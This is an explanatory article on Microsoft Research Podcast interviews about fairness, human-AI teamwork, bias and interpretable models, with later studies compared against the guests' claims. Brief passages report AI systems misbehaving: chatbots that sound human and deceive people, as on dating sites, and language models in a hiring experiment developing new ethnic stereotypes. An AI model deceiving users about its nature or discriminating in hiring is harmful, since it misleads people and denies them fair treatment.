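# Gretchen Huizinga's Microsoft Research Podcast interviews on fairness, accountability and responsible AI

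## The podcast, the host and the episodes

The Microsoft Research Podcast is an interview show about computer science that Microsoft's research division has published since late 2017. Gretchen Huizinga hosted it for the first two and a half years. Most weeks she talked to one of the division's scientists about their work, in fields such as databases, cryptography and virtual reality. A few of her guests studied what AI systems do to people, how the systems fail, and who should answer for it when they do. She interviewed them between December 2017 and May 2020, well before ChatGPT, and the interviews are a good record of how Microsoft's researchers talked about the ethics of AI at the time.

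The show released nearly one new episode a week and had reached number 119 by July 8, 2020, according to Microsoft Research's feed. After a ten-month break, it returned in May 2021 with episode 120 and a new format, in which researchers interviewed each other in short series on economics, remote work and community technology. Hosts included the economist Hunt Allcott and Microsoft's chief scientist, Jaime Teevan. Huizinga came back on May 3, 2023 with *Collaborators*, a series about Microsoft researchers and the people they team up with. From September of that year, she also presented episodes of *Abstracts*, in which researchers explain a new paper in about 15 minutes.

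Huizinga said very little about herself on air. In 2017 she introduced herself by name only, but her name appears as Dr. Gretchen Huizinga in episode notices from 2023 onwards. She asked her questions as an interested outsider to computer science. When one guest mentioned "decision science", for example, she asked whether that was actually a field.

### How an episode ran

That guest was Eric Horvitz, then managing director of Microsoft Research. His interview of December 4, 2017, the second in the series, is typical of the format. The transcript from Microsoft Research (2017) begins with a clip of Horvitz remembering when he decided, in fourth or fifth grade, to do science. Huizinga then reads the show's standard introduction and a scripted account of his career. She first asks whether he wants to start with a huge question, then asks what the goal of AI is.

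Horvitz answered that his goal was to understand how brains produce minds. They then discussed his doctoral thesis, on deciding when to stop thinking and act. His example was a patient gasping for breath from one of two possible causes, each needing a different treatment. A computer that reasons longer will give a better diagnosis, but the patient gets worse in the meantime, so the program also has to estimate the value of reasoning further. Huizinga remarked that a fast decision can have worse consequences, and Horvitz told her she had just written the abstract of his dissertation. He then described machines that would make up for the particular weaknesses of human thinking, an idea he and his colleagues call complementarity.

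Huizinga and Horvitz had both read David McCullough's biography of the Wright brothers. About halfway through the interview, she quoted an onlooker from it who was sure that God did not intend man to fly, then asked what Horvitz would say to the brilliant and successful technologists who warned that with AI "we're summoning the demon."

Horvitz said he understood where such warnings came from, and that a machine able to outwit people would raise real safety questions. He also argued that the work needed to make present systems trustworthy in high-stakes uses is similar to the work needed to make far more powerful ones safe. He then described a February 2017 meeting he had helped organize. The organizers asked roughly 50 computer scientists and people in related fields to write down their worst fears about AI, along with the exact steps that would lead to each disaster. One team defended each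 of six scenarios while another tried to discredit it in front of everyone.

Huizinga did not ask what the six were, or how many survived. She joked about what could possibly go wrong, and a little later summed up Horvitz's philosophy as a positive outlook, in contrast to Luddites who stick wrenches in the machines. When Horvitz said that automation would make people value human teachers, doctors and songwriters more, she told him she was happy that "you are actually running this joint". The drawback of this friendly style is that she did not test his answer to the big objection, though she did raise it plainly, which many corporate interviewers would not have done.

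The last third of the interview is personal. Horvitz had come to Microsoft for "six months, maximum" and had stayed for almost 25 years. Huizinga asked why a gifted student should go into research and what to consider when planning a career. Horvitz advised exploring for a while and not specializing too soon. She did not ask him "What keeps you up at night?", as she did in other interviews, because the demon served the same purpose. Many notices for later episodes also promise a personal story, sometimes as a tease, such as how boredom, an old robot and several "book runs" between India and the US led a guest to a career in research.

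Microsoft published the podcast, and every guest in the 31 new episodes from September 2019 to July 2020 either worked at the company or held a residency there. The Horvitz episode ends with an invitation to visit the company's website to learn about its vision for the future of AI. Whatever the terms on which Microsoft engaged Huizinga, she was questioning its staff on its own channel, with no outside critic taking part. Some guests were still frank, particularly about failure, but the interviews are much better evidence of what these researchers believed and were willing to say in public than of what Microsoft did.

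### Responsible AI, FATE and Aether

*Responsible AI* is the practice of designing, building and deploying AI systems so that they are fair, reliable, safe and trustworthy. It is not a finished standard. Jenn Wortman Vaughan, who works on it at Microsoft, said in a conversation from Microsoft Research (2025) that "responsible AI is really all about the messes". She had trained in theory, where she modeled people as mathematically ideal, with well-defined preferences. Real people and the data about them forced her to give up those assumptions.

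*FATE* stands for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, and names both a research area and the groups at Microsoft Research that work on it. Fairness here mostly concerns whether a system serves some groups of people worse than others, accountability who answers for the results, and transparency whether anybody can see how the system reached them. The group's own page, Microsoft Research's *FATE* (2017), places it in the New York City laboratory and describes its subject as the "complex societal implications" of AI. It also lists fields the group draws on, including sociology, anthropology, media studies, political science and law. That breadth reflects a view found in several of the interviews, that the problem is *sociotechnical*. On this view, the problem lies in the people and institutions around a system as well as in its data and code, so a programmer cannot fix all of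 it by changing the program.

*Aether*, short for AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research, is Microsoft's company-wide advisory effort on responsible AI, with working groups on particular problems. FATE researchers study the effects of AI and publish papers about them, while Aether advises Microsoft on what the company should do.

### The episodes

The show was never mainly about ethics. Only four of the 31 new episodes in its last season under Huizinga are in the table below, and episodes from neighboring weeks covered topics such as storing data in glass and protecting secrets from quantum computers. Seven of the eight interviews are with researchers, most of whom discuss systems or methods they have worked on themselves. The eighth is with Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, who came on to discuss a book and speaks for the company in a way the researchers do not.

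| Episode | Date | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | December 4, 2017 | Eric Horvitz | The goals of AI, machines as partners for people, and fears about the technology |
| 9 | January 2018 | Ece Kamar | How people can find and correct what AI systems get wrong |
| 26 | May 30, 2018 | Rich Caruana | Why deep neural networks are hard to understand, and simpler models that people can read |
| 30 | June 2018 | Fernando Diaz | Fairness and ethics in AI |
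| 102 | December 11, 2019 | Besmira Nushi | Building AI for the performance of a human-machine team, and mapping where it fails |
| 105 | February 5, 2020 | Saleema Amershi | Planning for failure early in development and making users part of the process |
| 113 | April 1, 2020 | Brad Smith | His book *Tools and Weapons*, and ten technology policy issues for the 2020s |
| 116 | May 27, 2020 | Siddhartha Sen | Algorithms that combine human and machine solutions, and AI that is safe to deploy |

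Nushi and Amershi both belonged to the Adaptive Systems and Interaction group, and their episodes came out eight weeks apart, so some overlap is to be expected. Caruana approached the subject differently. According to Microsoft Research's summary of his episode, he complained that the rise of deep neural networks had made machine predictions harder for people to understand, and he offered a class of smaller models instead.

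In these years, most researchers on fairness used "AI" to mean a predictive model, a program that learns from past cases to sort or score new ones. Hanna Wallach, a member of FATE, recalled in the 2025 conversation with Wortman Vaughan that academic work on fairness was then "super focused" on simple numerical measures for such models. When she and her colleagues interviewed practitioners at Microsoft and elsewhere, they were surprised to find that many were building other things, including systems that worked with language.

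Expectations of AI were also lower then. Horvitz told Huizinga in December 2017 that no AI system matched a toddler's common sense or understanding that a glass holds water. In March 2023 the mathematician Sébastien Bubeck discussed GPT-4 on the same podcast. He and his co-authors had seen "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in the OpenAI model. The earlier guests' statements about what machines could not do therefore need to be read with their dates in mind.

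A few of Huizinga's later interviews, which belong to this second period, return to the old questions. On October 23, 2023 she talked to Andy Gordon and Carina Negreanu about "co-audit", their term for tools that help people double-check a generative model's output. On December 6, 2023 she interviewed Xing Xie of Microsoft Research Asia about a paper in which he and his co-authors propose evaluating general-purpose AI with psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental traits and abilities. The usual tests suit systems built for one task, and they wanted a method that would still work for systems that can do many. Xie appeared again on May 5, 2025 to present a white paper on AI and society, though the notice for that episode doesn't list a host.

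Huizinga's interview with Abigail Sellen, a social scientist who studies how people use computers, followed on May 23, 2024. They discussed how to design AI around people, drawing on a research program about the effects of AI on human thinking and the economy. Kamar also returned to the podcast, on April 13, 2023, by then as deputy director of the Redmond laboratory. Ashley Llorens, an AI scientist at Microsoft, hosted that episode instead of Huizinga, as part of *AI Frontiers*, his series about GPT-4 and its successors.

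### Hanna Wallach

Readers who know this field often connect Wallach with Huizinga's interviews because she is one of the best-known members of FATE and her career has followed the same path as the subject. She earned a doctorate at Cambridge on machine learning for text, became a founding member of an institute for computational social science at the University of Massachusetts, and then joined Microsoft Research in New York because, she said, it was the only employer that wanted her to continue the same research.

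Wallach's work with Wortman Vaughan began after a panel in Washington, around 2016, where a speaker claimed that AI would soon remove all uncertainty from human decisions. Wortman Vaughan returned to New York furious and complained to Wallach, who had spent years in a branch of statistics focused on stating uncertainty. They began reading new papers on "interpretable" models and noticed that many neither specified who would interpret the models nor included tests with people. So they ran controlled experiments with human participants and found that intuition is often a poor guide to what makes a model understandable. According to Wortman Vaughan, this kind of research was soon directly informing company policy.

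Wallach has discussed her work on the podcast at least twice, neither time with Huizinga. Llorens interviewed her on September 28, 2023 about measuring and reducing the harms that AI systems cause, including her team's part in the launch of Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot for web search. On December 1, 2025, Wortman Vaughan hosted an episode with her marking twenty years of the Women in Machine Learning workshop, which they had helped found as students. The feed from September 2019 to April 2026 has no other episode with Wallach as a guest, so if Huizinga ever interviewed her for the show, it was before September 2019.

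## People and machines working together

Horvitz's idea of complementarity is that people and machines have different strengths and make different mistakes, so a pair can do better than either alone. He told Huizinga that psychologists have spent about 125 years documenting the biases and limits of the human mind, and that he wanted to build systems that use their findings. Such a system would account for what its user tends to forget, how many things they can handle at once, and why they find a particular math concept hard. It would "know when to come forward" and otherwise stay almost invisible.

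Horvitz called the timing *coordination*, and he thought it was part of what makes people and machines work well together. His example was a surgical robot at Johns Hopkins University. The surgeon and the robot work on a stitch together, each constantly watching and responding to the other. The robot can be useful without being as good as the surgeon, as long as it covers what the surgeon misses.

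Kamar divided the work between people and machines more explicitly in the interview that Microsoft Research (2018) published on January 24. Machines are good at recognizing patterns, she said, and at doing repetitive tasks on a large scale. People have common sense and creativity, can reason about what would have happened if things had been different, and can learn from very few examples. She quoted her doctoral adviser, Barbara Grosz: "We already know how to replicate human intelligence: we have babies." Grosz concluded that researchers should look for ways to augment human intelligence instead.

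Suppose a person and a machine judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases. Each gets 10 wrong, but they have only 2 of those errors in common. If they divide the work perfectly, so that whoever is right decides whenever they disagree, the pair makes only those 2 errors. If the person always defers to the machine, the pair makes 10, the same as the machine alone.

The whole difference comes from the 16 cases on which they disagree. A person who settles those by tossing a coin will get about 8 wrong, and the 2 shared errors bring the total back to 10. Even reducing the total to 6 requires picking the right side in 12 of the 16. So the two need to make different mistakes, and someone also has to know which of them to trust in each case.

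### Training a model for the team

Nushi explained how developers could help people work with AI in Microsoft Research's *Adaptive systems, machine learning and collaborative AI with Dr. Besmira Nushi* (2019). Until then, she said, they had tuned AI to "play alone in the field". A person who makes the final decision must be able to tell when the machine is likely to be wrong. Nushi called this *predictability of errors* and wanted developers to measure it alongside accuracy.

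Nushi would add predictability to both model selection and the training objective. Developers usually train many versions of a model with different settings, in a process called grid search, and keep the most accurate. Nushi wanted them to compare the versions on predictability too. They could also add a weighted score for predictability to the training objective, or loss function, which measures how well the model is doing during training, or set a limit that the model must not cross. When Huizinga asked about tradeoffs, Nushi agreed that there is always one, and said her group's job was to make it visible to the developer who has to choose.

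Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out a version of this mathematically. Kamar and Horvitz were among the co-authors. In their model, the machine recommends an answer and states how confident it is. The person either accepts the answer or solves the case without help. A correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one costs β points, and solving the case costs λ points of effort. Let *p* be the machine's confidence and *a* the person's accuracy. Accepting then earns *p* − (1 − *p*)β on average, while solving earns *a* − (1 − *a*)β − λ. A rational person therefore accepts whenever

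*p* ≥ *a* − λ/(1 + β).

The threshold is 0.75 if the person never errs, a mistake loses 1 point, and solving the problem loses half a point. Below the threshold, the person does the work anyway, so the machine's accuracy on those cases makes no difference to the team. A model can therefore get worse on those cases in exchange for getting better on the ones the person will accept, a trade-off that ordinary training does not account for.

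The experiments were less convincing than the argument. On hospital records used to predict deaths, a linear model trained for the team lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, while the team's expected score rose from 0.694 to 0.76. But the expected score is based on the model's own stated confidence. When Bansal and colleagues scored decisions by whether they were actually right or wrong, the score fell from 0.8 to 0.765. It fell on all four real-world datasets, with both kinds of model they tried.

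They also didn't test real people. Their calculations assume a rational person who takes the machine's confidence at face value, a policy they warned "can be dangerous" in real settings. Their most practical finding may be that the machine is sometimes better left out. On data about credit risk and reoffending, a team using the most accurate linear model had a slightly lower expected score than a flawless person working alone.

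Another approach is to let the machine choose when to consult a person. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) trained a model jointly on that choice and on its main task. It learned to consult people more often on the kinds of cases that were hard for it. On images from a breast cancer contest, joint training reduced the overall loss by a modest 2%.

### The 85 percent claim

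The same contest seems to be the source of a figure in Kamar's interview. She told Huizinga that researchers from MIT and Harvard had a machine that diagnosed breast cancer from images nearly as well as human radiologists, and that pairing the two reduced human mistakes by 85%. Huizinga then moved straight to another subject.

Kamar didn't name the paper, but it is almost certainly *Deep Learning for Identifying Metastatic Breast Cancer* (Wang, Khosla and colleagues, 2016). The paper includes the figure, along with several qualifications that aren't in the podcast. The images were microscope slides of lymph nodes, which doctors examine to see whether a known cancer has spread, and the human expert was a single pathologist who looked at 130 test slides.

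The "error rate" is based on AUC, the measure Wang and colleagues used, not on a count of wrong diagnoses. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen cancerous slide gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect AUC is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The machine's AUC was 0.925, the pathologist's was 0.966, and the two combined reached 0.995. Subtracting the last two from 1 gives "error rates" of 3.4% and 0.5%, a drop of about 85%.

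Kamar quoted the number correctly but overstated what it showed. The researchers merged predictions that the machine and the pathologist had made separately. The result shows that the two made different mistakes, but not that a pathologist who sees the machine's answer will know when to overrule it. The advantage over the machine also didn't last long. *A Robust and Effective Approach Towards Accurate Metastasis Detection and pN-stage Classification* (2018) lists a Harvard and MIT system that scored 0.994 on the same test without a pathologist.

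### What happened when researchers tested pairs

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) report the broadest test so far in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results on different scales, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores.

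On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, complementarity gets harder to achieve as machines improve. They also found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference, which casts some doubt on Nushi's claim that interpretability is one of the things a collaborative system needs.

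In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a partial defense. They went back to the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers had been right. Without that feedback, people can't learn when a machine tends to fail, however predictable its errors are. Where participants got explanations but no feedback, pairs did worse than the better partner by 0.31. Where they got both explanations and feedback, pairs did better by 0.3, though the range of plausible values includes zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

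As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, the pooled experiments mostly predate today's language models. Newer studies have found much the same. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions on knowledge, long documents and deception to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people, then chose between the answers based on each side's confidence. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and this method couldn't identify those questions because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar problem on 717 items. A perfect rule for choosing between people and Anthropic's Sonnet model would have scored 70.4%, but the best of twelve combinations tested scored 53.4%, the same as Sonnet alone.

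Doctors have also had trouble working with AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomized trial in which access to GPT-4 barely changed physicians' scores on written diagnostic cases, although the model alone scored far higher.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photos of birds, in Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, in Vaccaro and colleagues | 55% | 73% | 69% |
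| Mixed questions, in Xu and colleagues | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| 717 items, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | 46.1% | 53.4% | 53.4% |
| Diagnostic cases with GPT-4, in Sánchez | 74% | 92% | 76% |

People and machines sometimes do better together. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people and a language model both started from a conventional algorithm's advice on how much stock to order. People who also saw the language model's proposal scored about 10% higher than the better of the two alone. AI can also help beginners a lot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of the top diagnoses were correct among students with a language model, against 32.4% among students without one. The second result shows only that AI helped the students, not that they did better with it than the AI would have done alone.

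The best evidence for planning the division of labor in advance comes from breast cancer screening. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 participants, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. According to Lund University, it also marked suspicious findings for them. Radiologists working this way found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard system of two readers, and their reading workload fell by 44%, as Sánchez reports. These results show radiologists and AI together outperforming the existing human system in real clinics and on a large scale, which is stronger evidence than Kamar had in 2018. The trial had no group screened by AI alone, so it can't show that the radiologists improved on the machine.

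### Jobs

Huizinga asked Kamar about what she called the three Ds, "disruption, displacement and distribution". Kamar said it was the question she heard most often from people outside AI, who wanted to know how many millions of American jobs would disappear. She gave no number, but said that some tasks would go and not all jobs would, because she knew from experience how hard it was to automate even the smallest task.

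She also suggested that online marketplaces such as Mechanical Turk, which pay people for small tasks, could provide work for those without traditional jobs. Kamar and her colleagues had shown that an algorithm could train workers for more complex tasks by putting the small ones in the right order. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, could direct people to training and job openings. None of these suggestions dealt with the third D, the question of who would get the money. Huizinga did not pursue it, and offered the reassurance that new economies grow out of change.

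Horvitz predicted that people would come to value human work more, and he was open that this was a hope. He gave an example from music. Colleagues in China had taught Xiaoice, a Microsoft chatbot, to write music and lyrics, and he found the result beautiful. But he still wanted to hear the country singer Waylon Jennings, who had lived through what he sang about. The example is believable as an account of taste, but it is little evidence of how many singers or teachers will make a living.

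MASAI fits Kamar's distinction between tasks and jobs quite well. The AI took over much of the reading, and radiologists kept the rest. Breast radiologists are in short supply, so the time saved was welcome, but in an occupation with plenty of workers, the same saving could mean fewer jobs. The GPT-4 trial is harder to reconcile with her answer, since diagnosis from a written case is the sort of open-ended reasoning that was supposed to remain with people.

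### What machines could not do

Kamar's reassurance about jobs depended on her claim in 2018 that AI worked in "verticals", with particular techniques for particular tasks, and was very far from general intelligence. Five years later, in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, she described GPT-4 as having "mind-blowing capabilities" that she hadn't expected to see for many years. She was also surprised by how general the model was. It wrote code, helped with academic papers and composed a poem about sunset in Cappadocia in Turkish, her native language.

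That poem produced "an emotional reaction" in her. In 2017 Horvitz wasn't so sure a machine would ever put a tear in his eye.

Several of the early statements no longer hold. One model now does work that once needed many specialized systems. Developers who used to supply large sets of labeled examples can often just describe what they want, so learning from little data is no longer a human specialty. The same is true of creativity, at least if one judges by the product, and of much of common sense. Any current chatbot can explain why water stays in a glass. In Xu and colleagues' tests, even a small model beat the majority answer of human raters by 19 percentage points overall. People did better on only one set of questions, about detecting deception, by 83.3% to 81.7%. Horvitz's remark that nobody understood how toddlers learn so quickly, or what consciousness is, was about gaps in science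 that better chatbots don't fill.

Kamar still argued for complementarity in 2023, but for a different reason. In 2018 she had argued that people were needed because machines lacked common sense. In 2023 she talked about keeping "the human in the driver's seat", with links to sources so that users could check the system's answers. The later argument is about who should be in control, and it doesn't depend on people being better at the task.

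### Feelings for machines

Huizinga also asked Kamar what should concern or interest us about our tendency to form emotional connections with machines. Kamar recalled experiments from her doctoral work in which she told some participants they were dealing with a person and others a computer agent. The algorithm was the same, but the two groups treated it very differently. The psychologist Clifford Nass had found that even a smiley face on an agent had an effect.

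Kamar then brought up Xiaoice, Microsoft's own product. She said that many people in China felt connected to it, and that perhaps it helped those who had nobody to talk to every day. Whether an attachment was good, she said, would depend on the application. Huizinga had asked about concerns, but Kamar named no case in which an attachment would be bad. Huizinga next asked how Kamar had come to work at Microsoft.

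Abigail Sellen was much warier when Huizinga talked to her in May 2024 for Microsoft Research's *Ideas*, a series about the thinking behind research projects. A machine that sounds human "can seduce us into thinking it's a human", Sellen said, and bots had already fooled people on dating sites. She objected to AI characters that talk as if they had thoughts and feelings. People talk to each other partly to learn about each other's inner lives, and in her view machines have none. She made an exception for entertainment, where users know about the deception and want it. Her rule is clearer than Kamar's "application-dependent", but it only addresses deception. It doesn't settle whether a lonely person who knows that Xiaoice is a program is better or worse off for talking to it, and neither researcher offered evidence on that.

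### Human skill in 2024

Sellen's idea of a good assistant was close to Horvitz's. She compared it to Jeeves, P. G. Wodehouse's fictional valet, who anticipates what his employer needs and knows when to get out of the way. But while Horvitz had wanted machines to compensate for human limits, Sellen worried that they might create new ones.

Most research on generative AI measured how fast or how well people worked with it, she said, and far less examined its effect on their thinking. Many people work out what they think by writing. If a machine writes for them, they may understand the subject less deeply and become worse at spotting errors in what it produces. Airlines put pilots in simulators because pilots who rely on autopilot forget key skills. Schools still teach arithmetic because people using calculators need to notice when an answer is far off. Nobody yet knew what the equivalent basic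 skills would be for children growing up with AI.

Huizinga pressed Sellen harder than she had pressed guests in the early interviews. She said she had been silently answering each of Sellen's questions with "Yes. That's going to happen", and asked whether there was a plan if the research confirmed it. Sellen said Microsoft was studying the effects on writing, comprehension and mathematics, and was looking for designs that would help people think more deeply. Turning to the economy, Huizinga cited the writer Clay Shirky's view that real revolutions go through a long period of chaos, and asked what was getting broken this time. Sellen replied that much of it couldn't be predicted.

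At the end, Huizinga listed some "deeply human qualities" that she had a hard time imagining in a machine, including empathy, creativity and working in a team. Kamar had listed creativity among the things people do better than machines, and Huizinga asked whether AI could help people keep their creativity.

Some early evidence supports Sellen's worry about skill. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely in colonoscopies to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. When they worked without the AI, their detection rate was 22.4%, down from 28.4% before they started using it. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so something else may also have changed. If the drop is real, it also undermines complementarity, because a doctor who has lost practice at finding adenomas is less likely to catch the ones the machine misses.

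## Biased data, unfair results and hidden errors

People can correct a machine's mistakes only if someone has found where it makes them. Kamar had been working on how to find them for about five years when Huizinga interviewed her in January 2018. She was looking for *blind spots*, the kinds of cases a model gets wrong because its training data did not represent them properly. Her example in the Microsoft Research transcript was a face-recognition system that fails on people with dark skin because its data included too few of them.

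Huizinga added a simpler example that she recalled from Kamar. A model trained only on pictures of white cats and black dogs will label a black cat a dog. Color separates the two animals perfectly in those pictures, so the model can tell them apart without learning about ears or whiskers. It will also score 100% on test pictures from the same collection, because they have the same gap as the training data. To find the error, someone has to test the model on a picture of a black cat from outside the collection.

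Kamar's group was building debugging tools that combined algorithms with human judgment, some of it from paid workers on online marketplaces. She also suggested giving users a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button so that a person could look at the cases users disliked. She said developers worked hard to raise accuracy on their existing data from 98% to 98.5% but spent very little time watching what their systems did in the real world.

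Having users report a program's mistakes works well when they can see them, as anyone can when a program misidentifies a cat. It works much less well for a program that screens job applications. A good applicant it rejects has no way to report the mistake, and the employer never finds out how well she would have done.

Collecting more data does not reliably fix biased data either, as Kate Crawford, who founded the FATE group with Wallach and Diaz, explained in an interview with Huizinga that Microsoft Research (2018) published on February 28. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard photograph collection for training face recognition, was about 79% male and 84% white. A collection can grow to millions of items and stay just as skewed if the new ones come from the same places.

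Crawford's other example, crime data, has a different fault. American police have stopped and arrested people of color and poor people far more often than others, so the records overrepresent them. Wallach made a similar point to Sam Charrington in TWIML's *Fairness in Machine Learning with Hanna Wallach*, a February 2019 podcast episode in a series that Microsoft sponsored. Anyone who builds a system to predict crime from past arrests assumes that arrests are a good measure of crime. More arrest records will only give the system more information about where the police make arrests. Crawford told Huizinga that "there is no quick technical fix to bias."

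### Errors behind an average

Diaz thought developers had to find out whether a system's behavior was biased before they could retrain it or add constraints. In Microsoft Research's *Examining the social impacts of artificial intelligence with Dr. Fernando Diaz* (2018), he said that most of his own work was on this first step, checking whether a system treated users differently because of who they were or which population they came from. He had seen laboratory assumptions fail with real users. He also thought web search researchers were well prepared for this work because their field had worked on evaluation since the 1950s.

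Nushi described a practical way to do it in December 2019. Developers usually report one number, such as 90% accuracy on a benchmark. She wanted them to split it by demographic group and by other conditions in the data, a practice called *disaggregated evaluation*. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 95% of one group of 900 people and for 50% of another group of 100, which is no better than chance. It is right for 905 of the 1,000 people, so its overall accuracy is 90.5%. But the smaller group has a tenth of the people and more than half of the errors, 50 out of 95.

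| Model | Group of 900 | Group of 100 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 50% | 90.5% |
| Second | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A developer who compares only the averages will choose the first model.

Nushi and Kamar were leading work on Error Terrain Analysis, a tool for finding such groups. Engineers give it the model's result on each example instead of just the total. A second model, simple enough for people to read, then searches for what the errors have in common, and engineers can use charts to move from an overview to individual cases. According to the Microsoft Research transcript, the team tried this approach on software that recognizes gender from photographs. Models trained only on pictures of celebrities made many more errors on women who had short hair, wore no eye makeup and were not smiling. Nushi said she would never have thought to look for that combination.

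She gave no error rates and did not explain the pattern. The most likely explanation is the same as for the cats: most of the famous women in the training pictures probably had long hair and makeup, and the model learned to use these to identify women.

The method has a statistical weakness that did not come up in the interview. Ten yes-or-no features, such as short hair or a smile, define 1,024 possible groups, and many will contain only a few people. If a model gets half of 100 people right, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. With 10 people it is about 30. The model will seem to perform badly on some groups by chance, so engineers need to use new photographs to check the tool's findings.

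### Harms that are not wrong answers

Diaz told Huizinga that bias was "just one of the social implications" of AI. Crawford, Wallach and two colleagues had reviewed the computer science papers on bias and found that they mainly dealt with *allocative* harms, in which a system denies somebody a job, bail or credit. They wanted researchers to study *representational* harms too, in which a system demeans or misrepresents a group. Crawford's example was an image search for "CEO", which returned rows of white men in suits, and the first woman was quite often CEO Barbie. A count of unfair decisions would miss this harm, because nobody loses a job over one such search.

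Diaz was interested in how recommendations affect culture. A music service that keeps recommending certain musicians will gradually change what its listeners like and affect which musicians find an audience. He said computer scientists would pick the best algorithm for listeners and deploy it without thinking much about the musicians.

Huizinga asked Diaz how he would turn this into a research project. He said he would ask musicians what mattered to them and whether they felt in control, bring in sociologists and anthropologists, and then try to design an algorithm that satisfied both listeners and musicians. He immediately called his description "extremely reductive" and wished someone from another discipline were in the room to correct him.

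He raised a good question here but had no findings. A service could recommend music equally well to every group of listeners and pass all of Nushi's checks, but still leave most musicians unheard, because the developers only break down results for listeners.

### Models that people can read

Caruana worried about errors that would raise a model's score even on a careful test. As a graduate student in the 1990s, he trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It was the most accurate model anyone had built on that data, but he advised against using it on real patients because nobody could tell what it had learned.

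The transcript from Microsoft Research (2018) gives his reason. A friend was training a different kind of program on the same data, one that produced readable rules. It learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project were alarmed, since they considered asthma a serious risk, but they could see how the pattern had arisen. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and already have a doctor, so they get help early. Hospitals consider them high-risk and treat them aggressively. As a result, they were roughly half as likely to die as the other patients.

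So although the rule was true, using it to decide who needed urgent care would be dangerous. A hospital that did this would give asthma patients low priority and take away the treatment that had kept them alive. An insurance company could safely use the same rule just to forecast deaths, because it would not be changing anyone's care.

Caruana assumed that his network had learned the asthma rule too, and he thought he could fix that. What scared him was that it might have learned other rules like it, about which he had no warning. He later found some. At Microsoft he and his colleagues developed *intelligible models*, whose workings a person can read and check. They built them on generalized additive models, which statisticians invented in the 1980s and which have the form

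score = *b* + *f*₁(age) + *f*₂(asthma) + *f*₃(heart disease) + …

Each *f* is a separate curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the predicted risk. In ordinary linear regression, every curve is a straight line. Caruana's group used modern machine learning to fit much more complicated curves, and he said the result was as accurate as the neural network. As he expected, the model they trained on the pneumonia data showed that asthma was "good for you". Heart disease lowered the predicted risk even more, because a former heart patient with a strange feeling in the chest is in an ambulance within the hour.

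Correcting these terms lowers the model's accuracy on the test data, because the test patients had received the same special treatment as the training patients. Caruana still believed the corrected model would be safer in the real world. His example is the best argument in the interviews against trusting a high test score.

Caruana claimed only that the old trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility was gone "for certain kinds of problems". The models suit records with meaningful entries, such as age or asthma. A doctor would learn nothing from a curve for one pixel in a photograph. For large neural networks, he suggested training a readable model to imitate the network and reading that instead, though he said the technique was not yet perfect. Reading a model also helps only if the reader knows enough to recognize an error. The asthma rule stood out because every doctor knew it was wrong.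 Some models are also closed for legal reasons. Caruana mentioned one that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, which courts had allowed its owner to keep secret.

### "This is just reality"

Amershi, who had begun to study what people think about bias in AI, described two common defenses of biased systems in an interview published on February 5 (Microsoft Research, 2020). Her example was a hiring system biased against recommending women for engineering jobs. She said many people argue that this is just reality, and that anyone who corrects it is adding their own biases. Others argue that AI is just math, so it can't be wrong.

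She replied to the first group that a model is a simplification and can't include everything that makes someone a good hire, so its recommendations are not reality, even if there are fewer women in technology. Huizinga said "Right" and did not argue the other side.

The reply is true but too weak. Every model simplifies, even a good one, so simplification alone does not show that a hiring system is unfair to women. Caruana gives a better answer when he says that a pattern can be true in the data and still wrong for the intended use. If a company has mostly hired men as engineers, a program trained on its records learns whom the company used to choose. The company wants to know who would do the job well, but its records contain nothing about the work of the women it turned away.

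Newer research weakens the defense further. Yildirim (2026), in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On*, describes an experiment in which language models assigned members of four invented ethnic groups to jobs and then received feedback on whether each hire had succeeded. All the candidates were equally likely to succeed, so the models had no difference between the groups to reflect. They still developed biases, and stronger ones than people had in the same game. InternetUA's *ШІ може самостійно формувати нові упередження під час найму* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the study, gives the researchers' explanation that people tend to try new options occasionally, whereas the models stuck with whatever had worked. A model whose first successful doctor is a Tufa keeps hiring Tufa doctors, so it gets no evidence that an Aima would have done just as well.

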